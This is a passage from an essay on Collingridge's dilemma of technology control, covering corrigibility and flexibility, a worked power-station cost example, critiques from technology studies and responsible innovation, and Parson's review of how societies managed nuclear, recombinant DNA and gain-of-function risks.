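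#### Three ways to describe the same choice

According to Croy, Collingridge described the art of deciding under ignorance in three equivalent ways, as making decisions that are easy to correct (corrigibility), as choosing systems that are easy to control (controllability) and as keeping future options open (flexibility).

His reasoning is easiest to follow with the example of a person steering a system through unpredictable surroundings. Each adjustment is a decision, and some will be wrong. The system is easy to control if the person can respond to an error quickly and loses little performance in the meantime, which means that each adjustment is corrigible. But correcting an adjustment requires an alternative, so corrigibility also requires open options. Collingridge warned that time is itself a "powerful closer of options", so waiting does not necessarily preserve them.

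The three descriptions are not exactly equivalent. A city that kept its old buses in case a new fuel failed would have made a flexible choice, but if it never inspected the engines, it might not discover the mistake for years. Genus and Stirling also define controllability more broadly than corrigibility, to include how well society can redirect a whole technology as well as how easily someone can correct a particular error. For example, a car company might fix every fault in its cars while residents had no say in whether planners built their town around driving. The three descriptions are most alike when somebody is looking for errors and the objections of the people affected can change decisions.

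The word "corrigible" covers two abilities that Bergen (2017) separates in *Reflections on the Reversibility of Nuclear Energy Technologies*. Bergen calls a technology reversible if people can both stop developing and deploying it and undo its undesirable outcomes. A country could stop building reactors and still have to look after radioactive waste for thousands of years. Some waste policies therefore require that future generations be able to remove the waste from an underground store. Bergen treats reversibility as a matter of degree that depends on the technology and its setting.

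#### What corrigibility costs

Collingridge accepted that corrigibility, controllability and flexibility are usually expensive. Besides the lost economies of scale, people have to pay for monitoring, as the bus example shows, and for keeping an alternative ready.

Collingridge's terms are slightly confusing. In a passage that Croy quotes, high controllability requires high control costs, but Genus and Stirling report that a decision is easy to control when its control cost is low. Both statements can be true if people pay more at the start to pay less for a remedy later. It is clearer to use "control cost" only for the remedy and to call the earlier payment the "price of flexibility".

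### A choice between power stations

This example uses invented figures. A country must decide how to meet its future demand for electricity, which will be either 1,000 megawatts (MW) or 400 MW. It can build one 1,000 MW station for £1,000 million, or up to ten 100 MW stations for £120 million each, ordering them one at a time and stopping when it has enough. The small stations cost 20 percent more per megawatt because they lack economies of scale.

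| Demand turns out to be | One large station (£ million) | Small stations (£ million) | Effect of choosing small stations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 MW | 1,000 | 1,200 | costs 200 more |
| 400 MW | 1,000 | 480 | saves 520 |

Choosing the flexible small stations over the large one costs the country £200 million more if demand is high and saves it £520 million if demand is low. A Bayesian would want to know the probability of low demand, *p*. The expected cost of the small stations, in millions of pounds, is 480*p* + 1,200(1 − *p*), or 1,200 − 720*p*. This is below the large station's £1,000 million only if *p* is above 200/720, or about 28 percent.

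A Bayesian can also value flexibility. Someone who thinks low demand has a 40 percent chance should order the small stations, which have an expected cost of £912 million. Collingridge disagrees with the Bayesian about whether anyone is justified in assigning that probability.

Another rule, minimax regret, does without probabilities. The regret of a plan is the difference between what it cost and what the cheapest plan would have cost, given how things turned out. The rule is to choose the plan whose greatest possible regret is smallest. For the large station, the greatest regret is £520 million, if demand is low. For the small stations, it is £200 million, if demand is high. The rule therefore favours the small stations. (Minimax regret is a standard rule in decision theory, not one of Collingridge's own.)

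The example leaves out running costs, interest and the harm from a shortage while the country waited for more stations. It also assumes that small stations are quick to build. If the country finished each station before ordering the next, building all ten would take a decade at one year each, but a century at ten years each. At the slower pace, the planners would have to order several at once and would lose much of their flexibility. Demand also depends partly on the choice, since in a hedging circle the large station may help to create the demand that seems to justify it.

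### How much flexibility to buy

Croy's main objection is that Collingridge's remedy depends on forecasts that Collingridge himself considered poor. If they are as poor as he claimed, then early in a technology's life, when flexibility seems most valuable, nobody can measure what corrigibility will cost or save. In 1908, for instance, nobody could have estimated the cost of monitoring air pollution from cars or the loss that the pollution would cause.

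In the power station example, small stations costing £120 million each are worth choosing if the probability of low demand is above 28 percent. The threshold rises to about 56 percent if they cost £150 million each, and to about 83 percent at £200 million. Someone who knows nothing about the probability cannot tell which of these prices is too high. Advising the country to prefer flexibility doesn't help, because the country needs to know how much extra to pay for it. Croy makes the same point about money for finding and correcting errors. A developer cannot spend its whole budget on this, and Collingridge gives it no way to decide what share to spend.

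Minimax regret only partly avoids the objection. It needs no probabilities, but it needs a list of possible levels of demand. The small stations are cheaper only if demand is 800 MW or less, because nine of them cost £1,080 million, more than the large station. If 900 MW and 1,000 MW were the only possibilities, the large station would be cheaper in both cases, and minimax regret would select it. Deciding whether demand could fall to 400 MW is a kind of forecast. Under true ignorance, the outcome that matters most may not be a level of demand at all, so the table would omit it.

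Croy also argues that Collingridge makes too much of the fact that mistakes are inevitable. The mistakes might be rare or trivial, in which case an expensive system for correcting them would waste money. People also develop technologies for a purpose, and when that purpose is urgent, such as finding a cure for AIDS, a less flexible approach that promises faster results can be just as reasonable. This seems right, although urgency also makes mistakes easier to overlook, so it is not always a reason to spend less on finding them.

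His objection to keeping options open is less convincing. He argues that every decision closes some options and opens others, and that the number of options is practically infinite, so trying to maximize it makes no sense. At most, he says, one can maximize the number of desirable options, which again requires prediction. But Collingridge's other measures do not depend on counting options. A country with one large station can in theory replace it with anything, just as a country with four small ones can, but it has much more money tied up in what it would be replacing. Flexibility can therefore be defined by the cost and speed of changing course, even if options cannot be usefully counted.

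### Judging the system alone

Collingridge's best reply to the main objection is that flexibility is "to be judged from the system itself". In a passage that Croy quotes, Collingridge imagines a controller who must choose between two systems without knowing what benefits either will bring. Nobody can predict how the systems will interact with their surroundings, so the controller cannot base the choice on that. But the controller does know something about the systems themselves, including how long each adjustment takes to have an effect.

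The reply works quite well for the power stations. Before the country learns anything from operating a station, it must commit £1,000 million to the large design but only £120 million to the small one. These sums are the same whether the mistake turns out to be a forecast that was too high, a fault in the turbine or a failure to foresee cheap solar panels, so the country doesn't have to predict the mistake to see which plan would leave more of its money uncommitted.

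It also answers Croy's claim that, under gross ignorance, people have no reason to prefer one path and may as well choose at random. People can know a good deal about what they are choosing even when they don't know what will happen, and a random choice would ignore that knowledge.

But the reply does not show how much to pay for flexibility. Suppose the small stations cost £300 million each. The country would still commit less money to its first station and could still stop after any of them, so the small stations would remain the more flexible choice. Yet four of them would cost £1,200 million and ten would cost £3,000 million, so the large station would be cheaper at either level of demand. Looking at the system may reveal which option is easier to correct, but Croy's objection succeeds on whether to pay for that option, because the decision requires some idea of how often mistakes happen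 and how serious they are.

The money tied up in a system may also be a poor guide to the harm it does to other people. A factory might stop making CFCs quite quickly, but the gas already in the atmosphere would remain there for decades. Collingridge could fairly reply that chemists knew CFCs were very stable, and so had reason to expect that any harm would last. This would have been a good reason for caution in the 1930s, even without any knowledge of the ozone layer. But it would also have applied to many stable substances that turned out to be harmless, because a property of the system can suggest that a mistake would be hard to correct without showing that a mistake is likely.

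Past experience can supply some of the missing information. Genus and Stirling note that avoiding big mistakes may require knowledge of similar decisions in the past, which people can have even when they know little about how a new technology will work. The country in the example could check how often forecasts of electricity demand had been badly wrong. It would need only good reason to think that the chance of low demand was above or below 28 percent, not an exact probability.

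Such evidence will not always favour flexibility. If the country's planners erred as much on average as the American planners whom Rocky Mountain Institute studied, a ten-year forecast of 1,000 MW would be followed by actual demand of roughly 900 MW, and the large station would still be cheaper. But the average error is not enough to choose between them, because the small stations are worth having for the occasional forecast that is wrong by half.

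### Keeping some corrigible options

Croy's proposal is more modest than Collingridge's. He would always include some corrigible options among the technologies people are developing, but would not require every technology to be corrigible. When people know almost nothing, they have little reason to commit entirely to one approach, so they should pursue a varied set. As their predictions improve, the case for particular approaches becomes stronger and variety matters less.

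Croy thinks the dilemma of control leaves out many technologies whose effects people can partly foresee while there is still time to act. The electric car in 1990 was new in one sense, but people could forecast its effects much better than anyone in 1908 could forecast those of the petrol car. He accepts that when people can reliably predict that a failure would be dangerous, they have good reason to develop the technology slowly and keep it corrigible.

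Suppose the country in the power station example could also build a 500 MW station for £550 million and add small stations if it needs them. This mixed plan would cost £1,150 million if demand is high, which is £150 million more than the cheapest plan, and £550 million if demand is low, which is £70 million more than the cheapest. Its greatest regret is therefore £150 million, lower than for the large station alone or the small stations alone. This result depends on the invented price of the medium station, but it shows that partial flexibility can be better than maximum flexibility.

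Collingridge's later work may have brought him closer to this position. He wrote a chapter on "resilience, flexibility and diversity" for *Accident and design*, a collection of debates about risk management. Genus and Stirling also take from his work the advice that governments should preserve alternatives and avoid using subsidies or tax allowances to favour particular technologies. This advice is hard to follow because a promising alternative may need a subsidy to survive against an established technology.

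Forecasts can be less accurate for a varied set of options than for a single choice, but someone still has to decide how many options to support and how much to spend on each. Croy rightly claims only to have reduced the need for prediction.

The order in which people try the options can lessen it further. Bergen sets out conditions that the philosopher Ibo van de Poel proposed for introducing new technologies as social experiments. They include monitoring, containing risks, avoiding lock-in and scaling up deliberately, so that people learn before a mistake can do widespread harm. In the power station example, the first small station generates electricity and helps show whether to order a second, so the country can begin with a poor estimate and improve it at a cost of £120 million a time.

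This is probably the most useful form of Collingridge's remedy, but it only works if the first step is safe enough to take. Van de Poel's conditions also require that people be able to reverse any harm or, if they can't, compensate for it. Croy's varied set of options has no such condition. If one of the technologies in it does irreversible damage, having several corrigible ones will not help the people harmed.

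## How technology studies criticised and reused the dilemma

Researchers in science and technology studies accepted the dilemma more readily than Collingridge's view of technology. Their main criticism was that he treated technology and society as separate, so that society could only try to control a technology from outside. Later researchers developed ways to influence technologies from the inside, and often cited the dilemma as a reason for doing so.

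### Johnston's criticism and Collingridge's reply

Ron Johnston, a science policy scholar, criticised Collingridge's view in *Social Studies of Science* in 1984. Genus and Stirling list him among the critics who found it "externalist". In an externalist view, engineers develop a technology for technical reasons, it affects society, and a government then responds from outside. This leaves out how customers, investors and officials influence the design while the engineers are still working on it.

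Collingridge replied in 1985 that the story of technology "obviously involves its social and institutional aspects as well". Genus and Stirling find this reply somewhat defensive, but his work largely supports it. In the year of Johnston's article, Collingridge and a colleague published a paper in the same journal that compared three models of policymaking and examined expert advice about lead in the environment. His explanation of why technologies resist change also relied heavily on planners, competing firms and experts with careers to protect.

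Liebert and Schmidt, in *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience*, argue that the dilemma views technology from the outside, as an engineer might describe a machine tool by watching it, predicting what it will do and adjusting it, without being part of it. They also contrast the title of Collingridge's book, *The Social Control of Technology*, with those of two collections published soon afterwards, *The Social Shaping of Technology* (1985) and *The Social Construction of Technological Systems* (1987). "Control" suggests a technology that already exists, while "shaping" and "construction" suggest that people are still forming it.

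However, the dilemma doesn't seem to depend on separating technology from society. The control horn is about the two becoming tied together through entrenchment. The prediction horn also still holds, because if users and designers keep influencing each other, forecasting a technology's effects requires forecasting what users will do with it, which is harder than working out the effects of a fixed machine. Someone who agrees entirely with Johnston therefore has more reason to expect *K*, the date by which people know enough to justify acting, to come late.

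The criticism does more damage to Collingridge's remedy. He held that people can judge a system's flexibility without knowing how it will interact with its surroundings. This requires separating the system from its surroundings, which can be hard. A reactor's lead time, for example, depends on licensing rules and public inquiries as well as on construction. If the rules count as part of the system, the same reactor may be more flexible in one country than in another, and a government could make it more flexible by changing the rules. Collingridge could probably have accepted this, but people would then need to know about institutions as well as engineering to judge how flexible a technology is.

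Looking at a technology from the inside also shows that *L*, the date after which control is slow and expensive, depends on who is acting. A minister may need years to change a product that its designer could change in a morning. This is the most useful point to come out of the criticism, because it suggests that a society can gain time by involving people who can act sooner.

### Telecare and the limits of design

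In *Does responsible innovation presuppose design instrumentalism?* (2012), Kiran examined a Dutch telecare project, in which nurses and doctors look after patients at home through communication technology. He objected to "design instrumentalism", the idea that designers can settle ethical questions by writing the right technical requirements. He argued that this ignores how patients and staff shape a technology when they use it, and recommended designs that leave them room to do so. According to Genus and Stirling, Kiran thought the dilemma implied too simple a choice between intervening "upstream", early in a technology's development, and "downstream", once it is in use.

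His recommendation is closer to Collingridge's than the criticism suggests, since both wanted to leave some decisions open until people had learned more. But people who can use a device in different ways may still be unable to give it up. Kiran, Oudshoorn and Verbeek, in *Beyond checklists* (2015), describe how telecare requires special centres and a new profession of "telenurses" to monitor patients. Some physicians refused to use the equipment because they would have had to hand part of their responsibility to the centres. Telecare could become entrenched in Collingridge's sense, because a health service that has trained telenurses and reorganised its physicians' work may find it hard to go back, however freely patients can use the devices.

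Kiran and colleagues also point out that people's moral standards can change along with a technology. For example, they argue that the contraceptive pill separated sex from having children and so contributed to a growing acceptance of same-sex relationships. If an analyst had correctly predicted this in 1960, many people would have seen it as a harm, though many of their grandchildren would see it as a benefit. Collingridge's theory of value allowed for such changes, because he thought that facts could count against people's values. But his statement of the dilemma assumes that people will recognise a harmful effect. If their standards are changing, even an accurate forecast may not be enough for them to decide whether to act.

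### Constructive technology assessment

Constructive technology assessment is a way of influencing a technology while its developers are still designing it. Schot and Rip, in *The past and future of constructive technology assessment* (1997), trace it mainly to the Netherlands and Denmark. They describe a change from assessing the impacts of new technologies to broadening the way people design, develop and introduce them. In constructive assessment, developers meet users, critics and other interested people, whereas in traditional assessment experts might report to a parliament on a product's likely effects. Schot (2001) recommends starting these meetings early and continuing them throughout the design process.

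This approach works on both horns. Users may notice problems that engineers would miss, which brings *K* forward. The developers can also respond before *L*, because they make many small adjustments and don't have to wait for a law. Schot and Rip call this "modulation" and discuss three strategies for it:

- **Technology forcing.** A government sets a requirement that existing products don't meet, such as a very low limit on emissions, and leaves firms to find a way of meeting it.
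- **Strategic niche management.** People try a technology in a protected setting, such as a fleet of electric vans in one city, and learn from it before they expand its use.
- **Loci for alignment.** Developers and the people who will have to live with a technology get regular places to meet and adjust their plans to one another.

A trial in a protected setting is very close to Collingridge's preference for small steps. Technology forcing fits that preference less well, because a government may commit a whole industry to a target before anyone knows what it will take to meet it.

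Schot and Rip also criticise the usual division of labour in which some organisations promote technologies and others control them. This division may contribute to the dilemma, because promoters are involved while a design is easy to change but have little reason to look for harms, whereas regulators have a reason to look but tend to get involved later. If so, reorganising who does what could reduce the dilemma without better forecasting.

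Constructive technology assessment can follow a good process and still lead to a bad product. Schot acknowledges that it does not automatically aim at a goal such as sustainable development. He judges it by how well participants anticipate effects, reflect on what they are doing and learn from one another. Genus and Stirling object that its practitioners have focused more on scientists, funders, policymakers and firms than on ordinary citizens.

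The organisers of a meeting about a new technology may also not know whom to invite. *The missing link in nanomaterials governance* (Rafols, van Zwanenberg and colleagues, 2009) examines materials whose special properties come from their extremely small structure. One researcher working on solar cells found that what he had learned about titanium dioxide crystals was also useful for airport security sensors and display screens. Manufacturers also put titanium dioxide particles into self-cleaning tiles and glass, which they sell to construction companies, and years later a householder may drill into them. A meeting about the original particles could hardly have included all these groups.

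Rafols and colleagues think people may be able to direct a technology that has few developers and a clear purpose, such as fuel cells. For nanomaterials, they consider early discussion valuable but insufficient, and recommend adding policies closer to the final user, such as building regulations and government purchases of renewable energy. These policies influence what people use a material for, which can remain easy to change after the material is well established. For example, a government could keep silver nanoparticles out of socks without changing how anyone makes the particles. This usefully qualifies the control horn, although such policies help less when a material is harmful in all its uses.

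### Prospective assessment and early knowledge of purposes

Liebert and Schmidt proposed prospective technology assessment. They argue that much modern research is "technoscience", in which the pursuit of knowledge and the development of technology are hard to separate. Researchers in such fields usually have a practical purpose from the beginning, so other people can discuss that purpose before anyone knows what the effects will be. For example, nobody can say what a crop engineered to survive a particular weedkiller will do to insect populations over twenty years, but the researchers proposing it will explain that farmers are meant to spray the weedkiller on growing crops. A funding agency can immediately consider whether it wants to fund this.

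Examining a technology's purposes improves on Collingridge's version of the prediction horn, which concerns only knowledge of effects, because it gives people some grounds for acting while the technology is still easy to change. But many of the worst harms have been side effects of technologies with unobjectionable purposes. A public debate about smoother engines or safer refrigerators would probably have ended in approval, without revealing the dangers of leaded petrol or CFCs. Purposes can also change, as they did when work on solar cells turned out to be useful for sensors and screens.

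Liebert and Schmidt value Collingridge's ideas on keeping technology controllable, but they think that taking his criteria seriously might stop people from developing new technologies altogether. They prefer to work with the dilemma without expecting to eliminate it. Their worry is justified if every technology must meet the criteria, since almost nothing is easy to correct in every respect. It is less convincing if people use the criteria to compare options. Combined cycle gas turbines, for example, were new and would have done well in such a comparison.

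### Responsible innovation

In 2013, Jack Stilgoe, Richard Owen and Phil Macnaghten published an influential framework for responsible innovation, with the dilemma as one of their starting points. Its four parts are anticipation, reflexivity, inclusion and responsiveness. A year earlier, in *Responsible research and innovation*, they had attributed the growing interest in the subject partly to "continuing angst" about the dilemma of control and partly to concern about the public value of science.

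Anticipation addresses the dilemma's prediction problem. As Genus and Stirling explain, researchers and other participants explore several possible futures without trying to predict which will happen. This is a sensible response to Collingridge's doubts about forecasting, because people can prepare for a possibility without knowing how probable it is. They still cannot prepare for outcomes they have not thought of.

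Responsiveness, the ability to change the direction of innovation as circumstances and public values change, addresses the control horn of the dilemma. Genus and Stirling see it as an unacknowledged version of Collingridge's corrigibility. But it leaves out the physical and financial signs of inflexibility that made corrigibility a practical test. For example, an energy ministry that listens to the public and is willing to change its mind also needs to have chosen a power station it can afford to abandon.

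The European Union made responsible innovation a theme across Horizon 2020, its research funding programme. Genus and Stirling complain that EU policy typically starts with technologies that established interests are already pursuing and then looks for social problems those technologies might solve, rather than starting with a problem and asking which technology would suit it best. Responsible innovation can then become a discussion of how to introduce a technology that somebody else has already chosen, which comes too late to influence the choice Collingridge cared about most.

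### What responsible innovation left out

Genus and Stirling conclude that writers on responsible innovation often cite the dilemma but seldom engage with the rest of Collingridge's work. They name about ten works from 2012 to 2014 that cite the dilemma, including the 2013 framework, and compare how these works use Collingridge with what he wrote. They do not say how they chose the works and give no figure for the share of the literature that neglects him, so their finding is the judgment of two specialists rather than a measurement. They also have a view of their own to defend, since they want responsible innovation to become more democratic.

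Their evidence also shows that some of the more detailed works do discuss corrigibility as well as the dilemma. But these works tend to miss Collingridge's several other ways of making technology easier to control. Genus and Stirling list keeping options open, making performance less sensitive to error, escaping the hedging circle, enhancing controllability, managing entrenchment, reducing the dogmatism of experts and avoiding the drawbacks of large scale.

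Planners in a hedging circle could invite the public, discuss possible futures and reflect on their motives, and still order too many power stations because everyone in the room considered a generous forecast prudent. None of the four parts of the 2013 framework would lead them to examine the circle.

Collingridge also accepted conflict between experts more readily than many people who organise public discussions of technology. He expected experts to disagree in controversies and saw nothing wrong with scientists acting as advocates. He thought they might sometimes come closer together by appealing to deeper, shared "background values", though Genus and Stirling note that people can dispute these too. They conclude that responsible innovators should explore disagreements rather than try to engineer a consensus. Collingridge also wanted people to keep scrutinising established technologies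 for as long as debate was possible, whereas responsible innovation has mainly concerned emerging ones.

Looser uses of the dilemma are easy to find outside these ten works. Rafols and colleagues, citing Collingridge's 1992 book, describe it as the claim that people cannot control technologies once they are well developed. This is only the control horn, in a stronger form than Collingridge's, and it omits the problem of ignorance. The loose description does little harm to their analysis of nanomaterials.

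Researchers in technology studies had thus largely separated the dilemma from Collingridge's remedy before most of the current writing on AI governance appeared. Some, such as Liebert and Schmidt, knew the remedy well and had reasons for not adopting all of it. Others seem to have adopted his statement of the problem and proposed their own solutions. Anyone who met Collingridge through the literature on responsible innovation would probably have learned that early public engagement was the answer to his dilemma, although he had put most of his effort into choosing technologies that people could still change later.

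### Who is affected, and what to do when time is short

Genus and Stirling also find gaps in Collingridge's own work. He wanted the people affected by a technology to have real influence over it, but he never explained how to identify them beforehand. This omission is awkward because he believed that a technology's effects are unknown at the start, which means that the people it will harm are unknown too. Children harmed by leaded petrol in the 1960s, for example, had not been born when the Surgeon General held his conference in 1925. Collingridge also did not explain how to include such people in a decision, or how to ensure that they had any influence against more powerful interests. Genus and Stirling accept that later programmes have not solved these problems either.

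Corrigibility may partly help people who were absent when a decision was made. If the decision is easy to reverse, they can still object later and get it changed. But someone has to listen to them, and for decades no one listened to the critics of leaded petrol.

Genus and Stirling also see a tension between small steps and the urgency of climate change. Moving cautiously limits the damage if the new technology proves to be a mistake, but it also prolongs the harm the old technology is already doing. Collingridge's idea of error cost applies to both technologies, so the reasoning that usually favours small steps can favour speed when the established technology is the greater danger.

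The conflict is less severe if "small" refers to the size of each commitment and not to the pace of change. A country can install solar panels quickly, and each panel is a small commitment that does little damage if it is badly designed. But the country may also need long-distance transmission lines, which take years to plan and build, so a government in a hurry would still have to make some decisions it could not easily reverse.

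## What the record of past technologies shows

Societies have sometimes controlled technologies despite the dilemma. Since Collingridge wrote, industrial countries have cut many kinds of pollution and made flying very safe, while other risks remained poorly controlled for decades. Edward Parson, a professor of environmental law at the University of California, Los Angeles, tried to explain the difference in *Social Control of Technological Risks* (2016), one of a set of symposium essays on what the law might look like in 2030 (Mnookin and Re, *Imagining the Legal Landscape*, 2016). He grouped well-known cases by what made their risks easier or harder to manage, but he did not count successes and failures, so his article does not show how often control fails.

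### Two conditions instead of a sequence

Collingridge argued that people know too little about a technology when it is new and have limited power to change it once it is mature. Parson kept knowledge and control as the two conditions but let them vary from case to case, so that either can be strong or weak at any point in a technology's life. Knowledge means knowing what the risks are, which activities affect them and how the harm comes about. Control means having the technical skill, administrative capacity, legal authority and political support to do something about the risks.

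He pointed to work by Ludwig, Hilborn and Walters, who found the same tension in fisheries, where no new technology was involved. Nobody knows exactly how many fish a fleet can take without exhausting the stock, and political pressure leads officials to favour the more optimistic estimates. The fleet then overfishes, even where laws exist to prevent it.

When the two conditions are separate, strength in one can make up for weakness in the other. A vague worry may be reason enough to require a safety device that is cheap and that nobody minds fitting, but it will not be enough to regulate an industry that expects to lose half its sales as a result.

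### New technologies that do familiar kinds of harm

A new technology can do harm in ways that people already understand. The designer of a new furnace may not know who will buy it, but can work out what gases it will emit and how they affect lungs. Parson thought that most of the major successes of the previous forty years were of this kind.

Control still came late. Manufacturers put millions of dirty cars on the road before anyone started cleaning them up, and people who wanted limits often failed at first. But limits became easier to win over time, as growing traffic and industrial output made the harm harder to dismiss and engineers found cheaper ways to reduce it. This is nearly the opposite of what the control horn predicts. It may be because cleaner exhaust did not require changes to roads, suburbs, or most of what else had grown up around the car.

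Parson added that catching up late counts as success only if the damage can be undone. A river may recover when a factory stops polluting it, but a collapsed fish stock may not.

### Systems with built-in precaution

Civil aviation and nuclear power are harder to understand in advance. Their worst accidents are rare and have complicated causes, so people learn about them slowly. Yet Parson counted both as successes. Fatal accidents in aviation were still declining when he wrote, and he gave these figures for nuclear power, with American coal for comparison:

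| Source of harm | Deaths, as Parson gave them in 2016 |
|---|---|
| Three Mile Island, 1979 | None projected |
| Chernobyl, 1986 | About 35 soon afterwards, and about 4,000 projected from cancer |
| Fukushima, 2011 | Close to none projected among the public from radiation, one or two among workers, and about 50 from the evacuation |
| US coal-fired power stations, in 2010 alone | 13,200 |

In a deliberately macabre thought experiment, he wrote that if the United States replaced its coal plants with Chernobyl-style reactors and had three Chernobyl-scale disasters a year, it would still save thousands of lives. That overstates his own numbers a little, since three disasters would cause about 12,100 deaths, only 1,100 fewer than coal caused in 2010. The result also depends on the estimate of 4,000 cancer deaths per disaster, which replaced an earlier United Nations estimate of 10,000. On the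 earlier estimate, even two disasters a year would kill more people than coal. His main point still stands, because the real rate was nowhere near two a year.

The coal figure is also awkward for him because smoke is a familiar kind of harm. Tighter controls had cut yearly deaths from 23,600 in 2004 to 13,200, but a risk that kills that many people a year is still hard to describe as well managed.

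Parson attributes the nuclear record to strong control, which made up for weak knowledge. Engineers could build in several layers of protection, so that one failure did not lead to the next. A few competent organisations ran the plants, which made it easier to monitor them and spread lessons. Hardly anyone opposed strict control in principle, because everyone could imagine what could happen without it.

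These advantages come partly from a history that few technologies share. Issues in Science and Technology's *Novel Technologies and the Choices We Make* describes how American officials brought nuclear research under the Manhattan Project in 1942, checked researchers' backgrounds and restricted what each person could know. After the war, the law made entire categories of nuclear information secret by default. These controls were meant to protect military secrets, not to ensure safety, but they put the government in charge before there was a civilian industry to resist it.

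The political agreement has since weakened. In July 2026, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) proposed dropping a principle that had kept Americans' exposure to radiation to a minimum for 50 years, according to ABC News' *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation* (2026). *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* (Patel, 2026) describes a separate 553-page proposal to change how the commission licenses reactors. *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed* (gHale, 2026) explains that changes the NRC put forward that September would apply to existing plants as well as new ones. The NRC has also adopted a final rule that lets reviewers rely more directly on earlier approvals of demonstration reactors by the Department of Energy or the Department of War.

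None of this shows that reactors have become more dangerous. Parson accepted that such systems may be too cautious, and some of the old requirements may have achieved little. But he treated support for strict control as a settled feature of nuclear power, and it now looks more like something governments can withdraw. A good safety record may even make withdrawal more likely, because people can see what it costs to comply with a rule but not the accidents it prevented.

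The mortality figures also do not measure inflexibility, which was Collingridge's main complaint about nuclear power. Building a reactor can be a mistake even if it runs for forty years without hurting anyone.

### Research that might go badly wrong

Scientists themselves raised the remaining three risks that Parson hesitantly counted as well managed. Each involved a small or unknowable chance that an experiment would set off a catastrophe.

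The earliest example concerned recombinant DNA, which researchers make by joining genetic material from different organisms. *Asilomar Across the Atlantic* describes a summer school in Sicily in 1971 where the biochemist Paul Berg lectured on combining DNA from a monkey tumour virus with DNA from a virus that infects bacteria. About eighty people then argued about the hazards until midnight. The experiments they discussed did not appear in print until the following year, so the concern arose very early.

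In July 1974, Berg and his colleagues published a letter asking scientists to hold off on two kinds of experiment. According to *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, these were giving bacteria new types of resistance genes, and joining genes from animal viruses to plasmids, the small loops of DNA that bacteria can carry. The letter led to a conference at Asilomar in California, and the work resumed under tighter laboratory rules. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned these concerns into guidelines that have lasted for nearly half a century. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposes to replace them with a policy that covers all biohazards and requires less paperwork for low-risk research. A comparison by NIH (2026) shows that the draft would cover natural germs that cause human disease as well as genetically modified material.

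Some physicists worried that collisions of heavy nuclei in new particle accelerators at Brookhaven and CERN could start a process that would destroy the Earth. Other experts thought this impossible. Parson notes that nobody needed a moratorium, because the debate happened while the machines were still being built. Collingridge treated long lead times as a sign of inflexibility, but here they gave people time to think. However, if anyone had found a serious danger, the builders would already have spent a great deal of money.

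Parson thought control was strong in these cases because governments pay for much of the research and can attach conditions to the money. The scientists also belonged to small, close-knit groups that could argue about the risks in detail with little inflammatory rhetoric.

#### Virus research since 2016

The third case was gain-of-function research, in which scientists give a virus or other germ new properties, such as the ability to spread more easily between mammals. When Parson wrote, the US government had suspended funding for some of these experiments while experts assessed the risk. It issued guidance in 2017 and a broader policy in 2024. On 20 July 2026, it replaced both with a ban on federal funding for "dangerous" gain-of-function research.

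The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bans work that seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving any of seven outcomes, if the result could seriously harm society. The outcomes include making a germ spread more easily, helping it resist treatment and recreating one that has died out. An independent body must review projects that only might have such results. Researchers who unexpectedly find they are doing banned work must stop at once and report it within 24 hours, and an institution that breaks the rules can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years.

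The government could stop research it paid for, as Parson would have expected, but deciding which research to stop has proved harder. 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese report on the dispute, says that 40 projects suspended in 2025 would stay suspended. About half of them concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. The report quotes the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long wanted stricter rules, as saying the policy could turn out too loose or too strict. The American Society for Microbiology objected that the ban would make it harder to respond to outbreaks, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down 'dangerous' gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*.

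Part of the difficulty is the dilemma's prediction problem on a smaller scale. Scientists do experiments because they don't know the result, but the policy requires them to judge beforehand whether the result is likely to be dangerous. If they guess too cautiously, useful work on treatments stops, which is also a harm, though a much less noticeable one than an escaped virus.

### Where control has struggled

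According to Parson, nearly all of the most contentious environmental problems of the previous half-century began when scientists discovered a new way something could do harm. In the 1950s, Haagen-Smit traced the smog in Los Angeles to reactions involving car exhaust. In 1974, Molina and Rowland showed that chlorine from CFCs could destroy ozone in the upper atmosphere. Cars and CFCs were already well established by then. People knew that exhaust and CFCs were entering the air, but not what they did there.

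Such a discovery is hard to act on at first. Some scientists sincerely doubt it, as they should doubt any new claim, and the industries it threatens have a motive to prolong those doubts. The law may also give nobody the authority to act. Governments gradually brought these problems under control, but more slowly and with more conflict than for familiar pollutants. Parson concluded that a new mechanism of harm is a better predictor of trouble than a new technology, which improves on the prediction horn of the dilemma.

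He thought climate change did not fit this pattern, because scientists had known the basic mechanism for over a century. They confirmed that it mattered two or three decades before climate change reached the policy agenda. He blamed the later controversy mostly on economic and ideological interests. Control may therefore fail even when people know about a problem early enough to act.

Other risks depend heavily on how people respond to a technology. A driver whose new car uses less fuel may drive further because each mile is cheaper, and Parson cites evidence that the extra driving can cancel up to a third of the fuel saving. Smartphones distract drivers and change how teenagers treat one another. The prospect of cheap climate engineering might make governments less willing to cut emissions. Regulators cannot find these effects by testing the product, and they may have to control how people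 use it, which is harder to enforce and more likely to interfere with personal freedom. Parson mentions the history of attempts to limit harm from firearms as an example.

The last difficulty is that one name can cover many different things. Parson's list already included artificial intelligence, along with genetically modified organisms, synthetic biology, cloning, nanotechnology and climate engineering. People argue for or against the name, but the risks depend on particular uses, so a law aimed at the name may restrict harmless work and miss dangerous work. Legislators who tried to ban cloning, for example, drew boundaries that researchers could easily get around. This problem is hard to avoid. In the 2026 virus policy, the government moved from lists of germs to a general definition of danger, which leaves fewer gaps but makes it less clear what is allowed.

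### Luck, hindsight and the choice of cases

When disasters are rare, a good safety record is weak evidence that a technology has been managed well. A technology with a 1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe each year would still have a 67 percent chance of getting through forty years without one. At 5 percent a year, the chance would be 13 percent. Parson admits that a few decades may be too short a test, but he points out that nuclear power and aviation have also had many smaller failures to learn from. These smaller failures help a great deal in aviation, where investigators can study near misses in detail.

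It helps much less with colliders and recombinant DNA. Parson accepts that the scientists may have taken a dangerous step and been lucky, and that their risk assessments may have been closer to ritual than to evidence. If the danger was never real, the precautions prevented nothing. The absence of a disaster is compatible with all of these explanations. If a risk could end humanity, there would also be nobody left to record a failure.

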